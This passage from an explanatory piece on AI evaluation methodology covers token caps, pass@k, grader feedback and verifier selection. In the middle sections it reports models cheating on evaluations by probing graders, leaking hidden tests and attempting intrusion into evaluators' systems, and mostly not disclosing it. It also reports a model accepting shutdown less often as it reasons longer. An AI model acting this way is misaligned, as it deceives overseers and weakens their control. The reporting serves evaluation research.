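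Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI suggested calculating it at several budgets to find the budget at which it is lowest. In an invented test, a model gets one attempt at each of ten tasks, and tokens cost $1 per million. It solves five of the tasks, after 4, 6, 7, 18 and 40 million tokens, and never solves the other five.

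| Cap (tokens) | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | $49 | $49 |
| 8 million | 3 | $73 | $24 |
| 20 million | 4 | $155 | $39 |
| 50 million | 5 | $325 | $65 |

As the token cap rises, the cost per success first falls, because fewer attempts are cut off just before they succeed. It then rises, because attempts that will never succeed keep running until they reach the cap. AISI and Irregular saw this pattern in their own data on difficult tasks, and AISI recommends setting the cap where the cost per success is lowest, to learn a model's capability without overspending.

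For a dangerous capability, that advice can set the budget too low. An evaluator who chose 8 million tokens in the example would report 30% for a model that can solve 50% of the tasks. The low point in cost per success mostly reflects the tasks that the model solves quickly, which doesn't help an attacker who needs one of the other two. Cost per success is more useful for estimating what a particular task would cost that attacker, and the evaluator should calculate it separately for each task.

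### Attempts that run out of tokens

When a model reaches the token cap without solving a task, the evaluator learns only that it would have needed more tokens, if it could solve the task at all. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Medical trials produce them too, because researchers know only a minimum survival time for patients who are still alive when the trial ends. If an attempt instead ends because the model keeps submitting the same wrong answer, a higher cap alone would not have changed the result.

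An evaluator can count the attempts that ran out of tokens to limit the range of scores a larger budget might produce. On TerminalBench with feedback, McFadyen and colleagues found that 65.8% of attempts succeeded, 21.0% ended in repetition and 13.2% ran out of tokens. With the same scaffold and stopping rules, the score at an unlimited budget would therefore lie between 65.8%, if none of the attempts that ran out of tokens could have succeeded, and 79.0%, if all of them could. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of attempts ran out of tokens, so the range is 68.7% to 69.0%.

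The true figure may often be near the bottom of the range. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 15, 30 or 50 messages to make predictions, such as which of four scientific papers would receive the most citations. Most models did better with more messages, though OpenAI's tended to level off sooner than Anthropic's. A model then classified 1,759 of the attempts. By its count, 504 (28.7%) had hit the message limit, and in 56% of those the agent had been stuck in a loop, often repeating the same searches or attempts to fix an error. Such an agent would probably have failed even with ten times as many messages. The model may have misclassified some attempts, but its results give evaluators a reason to read a sample of their censored attempts before describing them as near misses.

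### Why long tasks run out first

A cap does not affect all tasks equally. AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it, on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks. The relation was roughly a power law:

T = c · h<sup>β</sup>, with β between about 0.7 and 1.0

T is the number of tokens, h is the time a human takes and c is a constant. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. If a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens, a 20-hour task needs 8 to 20 million. A cap of 5 million is more than enough for the one-hour task but makes the 20-hour task impossible.

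AISI also gave round numbers of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than its own exponent allows. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so even with β at 1.0 the tokens would increase 60-fold, from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand. An evaluator planning a budget should fit the relation to similar tasks instead of using the round numbers.

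The real relation could also be steeper than the fitted one, because AISI's comparison includes only tasks that some agent solved. This censoring excludes tasks that needed more tokens than the cap. *Think Fast* (2026) did find a steeper relation when it compared human solving times with the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed. Ten times the human time went with roughly 15 times the tokens, an exponent of about 1.2. That study measured reasoning on questions, while AISI measured agents that also read files and run commands, so the exponents need not agree.

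Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why spending on inference goes up. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a human, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. A model that spends $20 on a task worth $2,000 of expert time is cheap even if it uses 20 million tokens. An evaluation can account for this difference by setting each task's token cap in proportion to the time a human would need, so that long and short tasks get an equally fair attempt.

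The overall curve looks smooth because it averages over many tasks, each with a steep rise at a different budget. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that, on a logarithmic scale, the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies little from one success to the next. The curve for a single task is therefore S-shaped. The model almost never succeeds below a certain budget and is much more likely to succeed above it, so several attempts at a tenth of the budget a task needs cannot replace one attempt at the full amount.

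### When more reasoning lowers the score

AISI's curves can't fall because each attempt keeps its best score, even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues graded only the first or last submission in attempts without feedback, scores were lower on most benchmarks. The difference was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then made it worse, and absent on SWE-Bench Pro. To show what a user would receive, an evaluator should plot the score of the answer the model would give at each budget, which can fall as the budget grows.

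*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) describes tasks on which accuracy can fall as models reason longer. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads up to five irrelevant pieces of mathematics or code, and must say how many fruits it has, which is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% when the distraction was mathematics, and to about 80% when it was code. OpenAI's o3 resisted the mathematical distraction, and it improved with more reasoning when the distraction was code. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As some of them reasoned longer, they gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Including a few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected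 this.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled tests, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the natural tests, they drew five answers to the same question and sorted them by length. Only the controlled tests show what happens when an evaluator raises the budget. The worst result, DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30%, appeared only in the natural tests, where the error may have caused the length. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes an explanation from earlier work that a model that starts on the right path finishes quickly, while one that makes an early mistake writes a great deal trying to recover. On logic puzzles, too, the decline was more consistent in the natural tests. In the controlled tests, Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered.

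Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks in tests of 2025 models with at most about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. Later work suggests the problem extends beyond a few trick questions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), researchers repeatedly interrupted six models and made them answer from their reasoning so far. Accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak, depending on the model. Part of that gap could be noise, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Most of the later steps changed nothing. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only wastes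 tokens, from harmful overthinking, which turns right answers into wrong ones.

These studies measured how long a model thinks before it answers, whereas AISI varied the total number of tokens over a whole attempt. An agent can benefit from a larger total budget while thinking too long at each step. McFadyen and colleagues allowed for this by fixing reasoning at 16,000 tokens per action, the level at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks. An evaluator should vary the two limits separately. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks, a long attempt improved quickly at first but eventually did worse than independent attempts using the same number of tokens in total.

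Longer reasoning can also change the results of behaviour tests. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being shut down. As the models reasoned longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of the other behaviour tests showed no clear trend. But a developer who tested Sonnet 4 only at low effort would have overstated how often it accepts shutdown at high effort.

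### Flat curves that come from the scaffold

A score can also stop rising because the scaffold prevents the model from using its tokens. A limit on turns or time may end the attempt long before the token cap. If the scaffold cannot shorten the transcript, the attempt ends when the transcript exceeds the model's context window. In both cases, the evaluator may report a budget of 50 million tokens and plot a flat line beyond the first million, although the model never used the other 49 million.

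An evaluator can find some of these cases by checking how attempts ended. On HealthBench, the cap was 10 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that between 99.5% and 100% of attempts ended because the model was repeating itself. On TerminalBench without feedback, 34.5% of attempts used up their tokens. The HealthBench result is therefore little evidence of what a model could do with 10 million tokens of useful work, and a cap of 100 million would have given almost the same score.

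Whether useful work is possible depends partly on the task. AISI found the strongest gains where agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. In a medical conversation there is no such check, so a model may have no way to tell which of two answers is better. AISI also suggested that the models may lack the medical knowledge, that the grading model may be unable to recognise further improvement, or that the scaffold may be wrong for the task. Raising the cap can't show which of these explanations is right. The evaluator would have to keep the cap fixed and change one thing at a time, for instance by giving the model medical references to search or by having doctors mark a sample of the answers.

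## Counting repeated attempts and feedback from the grader

An evaluator can use a fixed budget for one long attempt at each task or for several shorter ones. With several attempts, the score also depends on how the evaluator counts them and on whether the model is told that an attempt was wrong before it makes the next one.

### Calculating pass@k

The usual way to count is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs, on 164 short programming problems with unit tests. An evaluator could simply make k attempts at each problem and record whether any of them passed, but the result would vary a lot from one round of testing to the next. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number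 c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample. For example, if 2 of 20 samples are correct, 23.7% of the possible groups of ten contain neither, so the estimate of pass@10 is 76.3%.

Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate, p̂, into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p̂)<sup>k</sup> gives a biased estimate of pass@k. For the same data, this formula gives 65.1%. Suppose a model's true success rate on a task is 10%, which makes its true pass@10 65.1%, and the evaluator draws ten samples. About 35% of the time, none of the ten is correct and the simpler formula gives zero. Its average over all possible outcomes is 49.4%, almost 16 points too low, while the full formula's average equals the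 true value. The bias shrinks as the evaluator draws more samples.

The best sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's samples differ from each other, also depends on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a varied set of samples is more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who measures pass@1 and pass@100 at the same temperature will probably understate one of them.

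### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@10

A model with the same pass@1 on two benchmarks can improve by very different amounts when given more attempts. In this invented example, the model solves 10% of the tasks on each benchmark with one attempt per task.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| 20% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 10% | 44.6% | 50.0% |

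With enough attempts, a model will eventually solve every task on the benchmark with equal tasks, but only half the tasks on the uneven one. At $10 per attempt, solving a task on the equal benchmark costs $100 on average, while each solvable task on the uneven benchmark costs $50 on average.

The evaluator therefore has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Putting the overall 10% success rate into the formula would give 65.1% for both benchmarks. Telling a hard task from an impossible one also takes a fair number of samples. With five attempts per task, a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all five in 59% of cases.

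### Finding a correct answer and recognising it

A model with a high pass@k can produce a correct answer, but the user still has to pick it out. In 2021, Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the unit tests and picks the best sample. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the unit tests were used to choose among them. It solved 44.5% when the sample with the highest average probability under the model was chosen instead. Most of the 40-point gain therefore depended on having the tests.

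AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, relied on even more samples. According to figures METR quotes, its accuracy rose from almost 0% on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. A contestant can't submit a million programs, so AlphaCode filtered and clustered its samples down to a small set of submissions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes this method and reports that the system performed at about the level of the median competitor.

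*Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) names the two parts of the problem coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. Precision, often called selection, is the ability to identify the correct sample. With up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics and programming tasks, coverage rose smoothly enough to fit a power law on most tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the coverage of the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which used stronger models, solved 43% with one attempt.

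Repeated attempts could also be cheaper than a better model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. One attempt per bug solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These comparisons assume the user can run tests to find which of the five repairs works.

On MATH, which has no such tests, coverage rose much more than the accuracy of the selected answers. The coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also selected answers by majority vote and with reward models, the imperfect verifiers that the next section covers. The largest improvement in accuracy from these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Coverage can also be high for a model that is nearly useless in practice. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, answered 0.27%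 of the MATH problems correctly with one sample and covered 57% with 10,000. Since only the final answer counted, some of those successes may have been lucky guesses.

Hariri and colleagues therefore use pass@k to diagnose the pool of candidate answers and report it separately from the whole system's score. They also distinguish finding one correct answer from being correct consistently. A model that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a pass@10 of almost 100%, but it gets all ten right only 35% of the time, which is the figure a company needs if it lets the model handle ten customer accounts unsupervised.

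### What AISI found about extra attempts

McFadyen and colleagues tested two ways of giving a model more attempts. In the resubmission test, a model could keep submitting answers within one run, with or without oracle feedback. In the parallel test, they compared one run on the full budget with ten independent runs on a tenth of the budget each. HealthBench answers are scored from 0 to 1, not pass or fail, so for these comparisons the researchers counted a score above the median, 0.38, as a success.

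| Benchmark | Gain from resubmission, no feedback | Gain from resubmission, oracle feedback | One run, full budget | Ten runs, a tenth each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |
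| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. The models got about 24% of its questions right on their first submission. Further submissions raised this to about 33% without feedback and to almost 50% with it. SWE-Bench Pro was the only other benchmark where feedback made a statistically significant difference to success.

Without feedback, 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept repeating an answer. A model that learns its answer is wrong has a reason to try another. Successful runs with feedback used slightly more submissions than those without, so feedback seems to have kept the models searching instead of leading them to the answer sooner. Getting 90% of the gain took 12 or 13 submissions, compared with three on FrontierMath. Some of the gain may come from eliminating wrong answers rather than from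 knowledge. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions so that models could not work through the options, but a model can still guess repeatedly when the answer is, say, a small whole number.

The gains without feedback also depend on the answer key, because the researchers used it afterwards to credit each run with its best submission, which is pass@k within a single run. As described above, most results were lower when only the first or last submission counted. In a small pilot, using a second model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks. To measure what a user without an answer key would receive, an evaluator has to both turn off the feedback and stop crediting the best submission.

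Splitting the budget into ten runs helped a lot on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam and little elsewhere. Both consist of questions that a model can answer in a short run, so a tenth of the budget is usually enough. Ten runs overtook one run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, the model has to build up work in files or programs, and ten runs overtook one only at 5 to 30 million tokens. The 2.8-point gain on FrontierMath's 12 problems amounts to only about a third of a problem per model.

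Newer models gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks, though this is a loose pattern based on only six models. This is probably partly because newer models already solve more tasks in a single run and have less room to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, because on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs of 1 million tokens each than with one run of 10 million. The shorter runs probably had too few tokens for the hardest problems these models could solve. An evaluator who keeps using ten short runs because they suited an older model could therefore underestimate a newer one.

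### When feedback is realistic

McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic where a user can get the same information outside the benchmark. The clearest case is formal proof, where a checker such as Lean verifies every step and returns the same result to the user as to the evaluator, provided the formal statement accurately expresses the problem.

Attackers get good feedback too, but a server's owner may notice their failed attempts and block them. Many tests let a model fail as often as its budget allows. That is realistic for an attacker working on their own copy of the software, but it gives the model more tries than it would probably get against a guarded network.

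In programming, whether a user can check repeated attempts depends on which tests they have. A developer who wants to make a program faster can run its existing tests after every change. But when a new bug is reported, the developer may have no test that detects it, whereas a benchmark grades the fix with tests written to check it. An evaluator can reproduce the developer's situation by letting the model run the project's existing tests without limit and using the tests for the fix only on the final submission.

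A user with a question like those in Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench usually has no such check, or only a slow or expensive one. A chemist can try a procedure in the laboratory, but each trial may take days and use up materials. A realistic test might allow two or three rounds of feedback, far fewer than the 999 submissions AISI permitted.

### How extra attempts exploit mistakes in grading

Each additional attempt also gives the grader another chance to accept a wrong answer. If it accepts a share p of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of N wrong answers is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. If p is 1%, a model that never answers correctly would appear to solve 9.6% of problems with ten attempts at each and 63.4% with 100.

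McFadyen and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade two of their benchmarks, so they checked whether it had marked wrong answers as correct. Two stronger models regraded a sample of the answers from Humanity's Last Exam and found that GPT-4o-mini had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers, or about 0.05%. At ten attempts, that error rate could add at most half a point to the score, so it doesn't explain the 18.9-point gain from parallel runs on that benchmark.

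Their argument for HealthBench is weaker. The differences between the small model's scores and those of the stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24, and a score of 0.38 counted as success. The researchers argue that the errors cancel out because the small model marked too high about as often as too low. That works for an average, but pass@10 counts the best of ten answers. If the errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, an answer that deserves 0.25 would score above 0.38 about 29% of the time. If they were also independent, at least one of ten such answers would do so 97% of the time. The errors tended to cluster on the same questions, so the real effect is smaller, but some of HealthBench's 28-point gain from parallel runs could still come from grading errors.

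Models can also deliberately look for a grader's weaknesses. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on its capture-the-flag tests. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule to reach the goal. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer.

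The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often each model tried to cheat, based on AISI's chart: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. At that sample size, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat.

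These rates count attempted cheating, and AISI calls them lower bounds because the model it used to search the records may have missed cases. They do not measure how much cheating inflated AISI's scores. AISI has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating that remains in them.

Even if a model rarely attempts to cheat in a single run, it is much more likely to do so at least once over repeated runs. If each run has the same independent chance of containing an attempt, the chance of at least one in ten runs is 56% at Mythos Preview's rate and 78% at GPT-5.4's. Under pass@10, one successful cheat that goes undetected is enough to count the task as solved. An evaluator who reports pass@k should therefore review every task that the model solved in only one or two of its runs.

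Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable substitute for this review. AISI found that models' answers did not consistently disclose cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained no sign of cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

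Cheating had a much larger effect on a result from METR's (2026) pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In some tasks, the model used its intermediate submissions to sneak in code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

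METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard method counts the runs as failures, which understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the runs as successes assumes that the model could have solved all of the tasks honestly. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the time horizon, and the resulting interval stretches from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

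METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks, but based that judgement on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An evaluator in this position can report all three figures, as METR did, but can narrow the range only by repairing the tasks the model exploited and running them again. METR also believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task influence how often a model cheats, so the new instructions should state plainly which methods are not allowed.

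In a security test, marking these runs as failures can hide a capability the evaluator wants to know about. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task so that nobody could solve it. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. A table of pass rates would show only a failed run, so an evaluator should describe such an incident separately from the score.

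## Choosing one answer with a verifier

A user who pays for ten attempts at a task still needs one answer. The score for the same ten attempts can range from 0% to pass@10, depending on how the system chooses among them.

### Methods of selection

Majority voting needs no verifier, but it works only where software can check whether two answers are the same, as with numbers. Two working programs rarely match line by line, so voting can't choose between them.

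In best-of-N, a verifier scores every sample and the system returns the one with the highest score. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) applied this method to GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 school mathematics problems, using verifiers trained to judge whether a solution was correct. Researchers call a model that scores finished answers an outcome reward model. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) write in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that such models are relatively easy to train because the training data only has to show whether each final answer was right. A process reward model instead needs a label for every step.

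Weighted voting combines the two methods by adding up the scores of all samples that give the same answer. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem seven times, and an outcome reward model scores each solution from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Samples | Score of each sample | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting returns 12, best-of-N returns 20 and weighted voting returns 15. Weighted voting reduces the effect of a single overrated sample, because an answer usually needs several samples in its favor to be chosen.

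The verifier can also be a general language model acting as a judge, which grades or compares the candidates. This needs no training, but V and colleagues report that an off-the-shelf judge often does worse on reasoning benchmarks than a model trained to verify. Hariri and colleagues also cite studies in which judges were biased by the candidates' order and length. An evaluator who uses a judge therefore has to treat its prompt as part of the system under test.

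For programs and some other outputs, the system can run an executable check, such as a set of unit tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish such checks from ranking, which always returns the top-ranked candidate, even if every candidate is bad. A check accepts or rejects each candidate separately, so the system can keep drawing samples until one passes, or give no answer if none does. Simple checks can reject right answers. V and colleagues give the example of a rule that doesn't treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as equal.

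### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f. The system draws samples until the verifier accepts one, and returns that one. Each draw has probability pt of producing a right answer that passes and (1 − p)f of producing a wrong answer that passes. Rejected samples don't affect what the user receives, so the accuracy of the returned answers is

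accuracy = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The share of accepted answers that are right does not depend on the number of samples. For example, if a model is right 10% of the time, 100 of 1,000 samples are right and 900 are wrong. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones accepts 90 of the right samples and 45 of the wrong ones, so 90 of the 135 accepted answers, or 66.7%, are right. With a million samples, both counts would be 1,000 times larger and the share would be the same.

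A real system has to limit how many samples it draws. If the limit is ten, the chance that the verifier rejects all of them is (1 − 0.135)<sup>10</sup>, or 23.5%. The system returns a right answer on 51.0% of tasks, a wrong answer on 25.5% and no answer on 23.5%. An oracle that always recognised a right answer would return one on 65.1% of tasks, which is the pass@10.

A benchmark usually gives a missing answer and a wrong answer the same zero, which can hide what the user experiences. If the system returned one of the rejected samples at random instead of giving no answer, its score would rise only from 51.0% to 51.3%, but its share of wrong answers would rise from 25.5% to 48.7%. An evaluator should report wrong and missing answers separately, and state what the system does when no sample passes.

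The formula is easier to reason about as odds. Before the check, the odds that a sample is right are p to (1 − p), or 1 to 9 in this example. Acceptance multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 18 here, making them 2 to 1. For 95% of returned answers to be right, the odds would have to be 19 to 1, so the verifier could accept only about 0.5% of wrong answers. Showing that a verifier is this good takes a fairly large test. Even if it accepts none of 600 wrong answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on f is 0.5%.

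### When tasks differ in difficulty

The derivation assumes that samples are independent and that p, t and f stay the same from one draw to the next. This is reasonable for a single task, where f is the share of the model's wrong answers that pass, but it's usually false across a benchmark. Some tasks are harder than others, and a test suite that misses one kind of bug will accept the same faulty program every time the model writes it. Putting benchmark-wide averages into the formula therefore gives the wrong limit.

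The uneven benchmark from the previous section shows how large the error can be. The model has a 20% success rate on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, so its average is still 10%. With the same verifier as before, the results depend on the maximum number of samples:

| Maximum samples per task | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of returned answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 4.5% | 86.5% | 66.7% |
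| 6 | 31.7% | 20.3% | 48.0% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 37.5% | 28.4% | 34.1% | 56.9% |
| 100 | 40.9% | 58.8% | 0.3% | 41.0% |
| No limit | 40.9% | 59.1% | 0% | 40.9% |

Most solvable tasks get an accepted answer within a few samples. After that, the system uses its samples on impossible tasks, where every accepted answer is wrong. Raising the limit from 10 samples to 100 adds 3.4 points of right answers and 30.4 points of wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms the user as much as a right one helps, the best limit in this example is six samples.

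Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programming tasks. They used two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, that also have extended versions with many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to check whether accepted programs were correct. They drew at least 200 samples per task from each model for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. One program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so it passed them. For several models, even an unlimited number of samples would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. Under the formula, a model whose accepted answers are right 66.7% of the time can't match one that is right 70% of the time on its first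 try, however many samples it draws.

The researchers then gave each right answer a value of 1 and each wrong answer a penalty of between 0 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best number of samples was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models, even when computation was ignored. At a high enough penalty, not using the model at all was best. The result was less uniform at low penalties. False acceptances rose steeply with more samples for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

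The experiments used short programming tasks, models released in 2024 or earlier, and tests written by people. The verifier never rejected a correct program, because the extended tests include the original ones. Users who rely on tests written by a model would see correct programs rejected as well as wrong ones accepted. The numbers therefore won't carry over to a 2026 agent working in a large codebase, but the limit applies wherever a verifier accepts some wrong answers.

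An evaluator who measures best-of-N needs separate checks for selecting an answer and grading it. If Stroebl and colleagues had used the original tests both to choose the program and to grade it, they would have counted every false acceptance as a success.

### When picking the highest score makes answers worse

A reward model that ranks answers can also fail because, as it scores more candidates, the winner is more likely to be an answer it mistakenly scored too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as when the score continues to rise while the true quality of the answers falls.

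Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before Stroebl and colleagues studied false acceptances. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. Finally, they selected answers with a small model and graded them with the large one.

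The true score first rose and then fell as the number of samples n increased. For best-of-N it followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n )

Here R is the gain in true score over a single sample, and d measures how far selection moves the answers away from the model's ordinary output. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000.

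Because d grows very slowly with n, the true score also declines slowly after its peak. If the peak is at 100 samples, the formula gives 86% of the maximum gain at 10 samples, 92% at 1,000 and 56% at 60,000. By this law, an evaluator who draws ten times too many samples mostly wastes money. Results improved with a larger reward model or one trained on more comparisons. Using a larger answering model did not make over-optimization noticeably worse.

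Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, a higher score still means a better answer on average. If their variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. For the true score to fall, the reward model must make worse mistakes on the answers it rates highest. This could happen if it learned to reward some feature, such as a confident tone, that stops correlating with quality at extremes.

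In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) generated 390 images per prompt and kept the one with the highest aesthetic score. The average aesthetic score rose from 6.06 to 7.19, but a measure of how well the image matched the prompt fell from 0.71 to 0.67. An evaluation that used only the aesthetic score would have missed this decline.

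### How much depends on the reward model

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-N on questions with right and wrong answers. They drew 8,192 samples per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and used four reward models to choose among them. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
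|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

With the weakest reward model, drawing 8,192 samples on GSM8K gave worse results than drawing one. Smaller numbers of samples had improved results, so the loss came from drawing too many. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter reward model produced almost twice the gain of the 7-billion-parameter one, so the largest reward model was not always the best. The loss on MMLU could be due to chance, since the error ranges there are about 5 to 6 points, but the loss on GSM8K is too large to be explained that way.

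Huang and colleagues also derived how much error best-of-N can produce in the worst case. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall compared with a much better model is at most

C/N + ε√N

C is larger when the model rarely produces good answers, and ε is the typical error of the reward model. The first term shrinks with more samples because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The second grows because there are more chances to pick an answer that the reward model overrates. The best N is proportional to (C/ε)<sup>2/3</sup>, so reducing the reward model's error to one eighth makes the best N about four times as large. Nobody knows C and ε in advance for a real task, so the formula shows how the best N changes with them but can't be used to calculate it.

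### Preventing the decline
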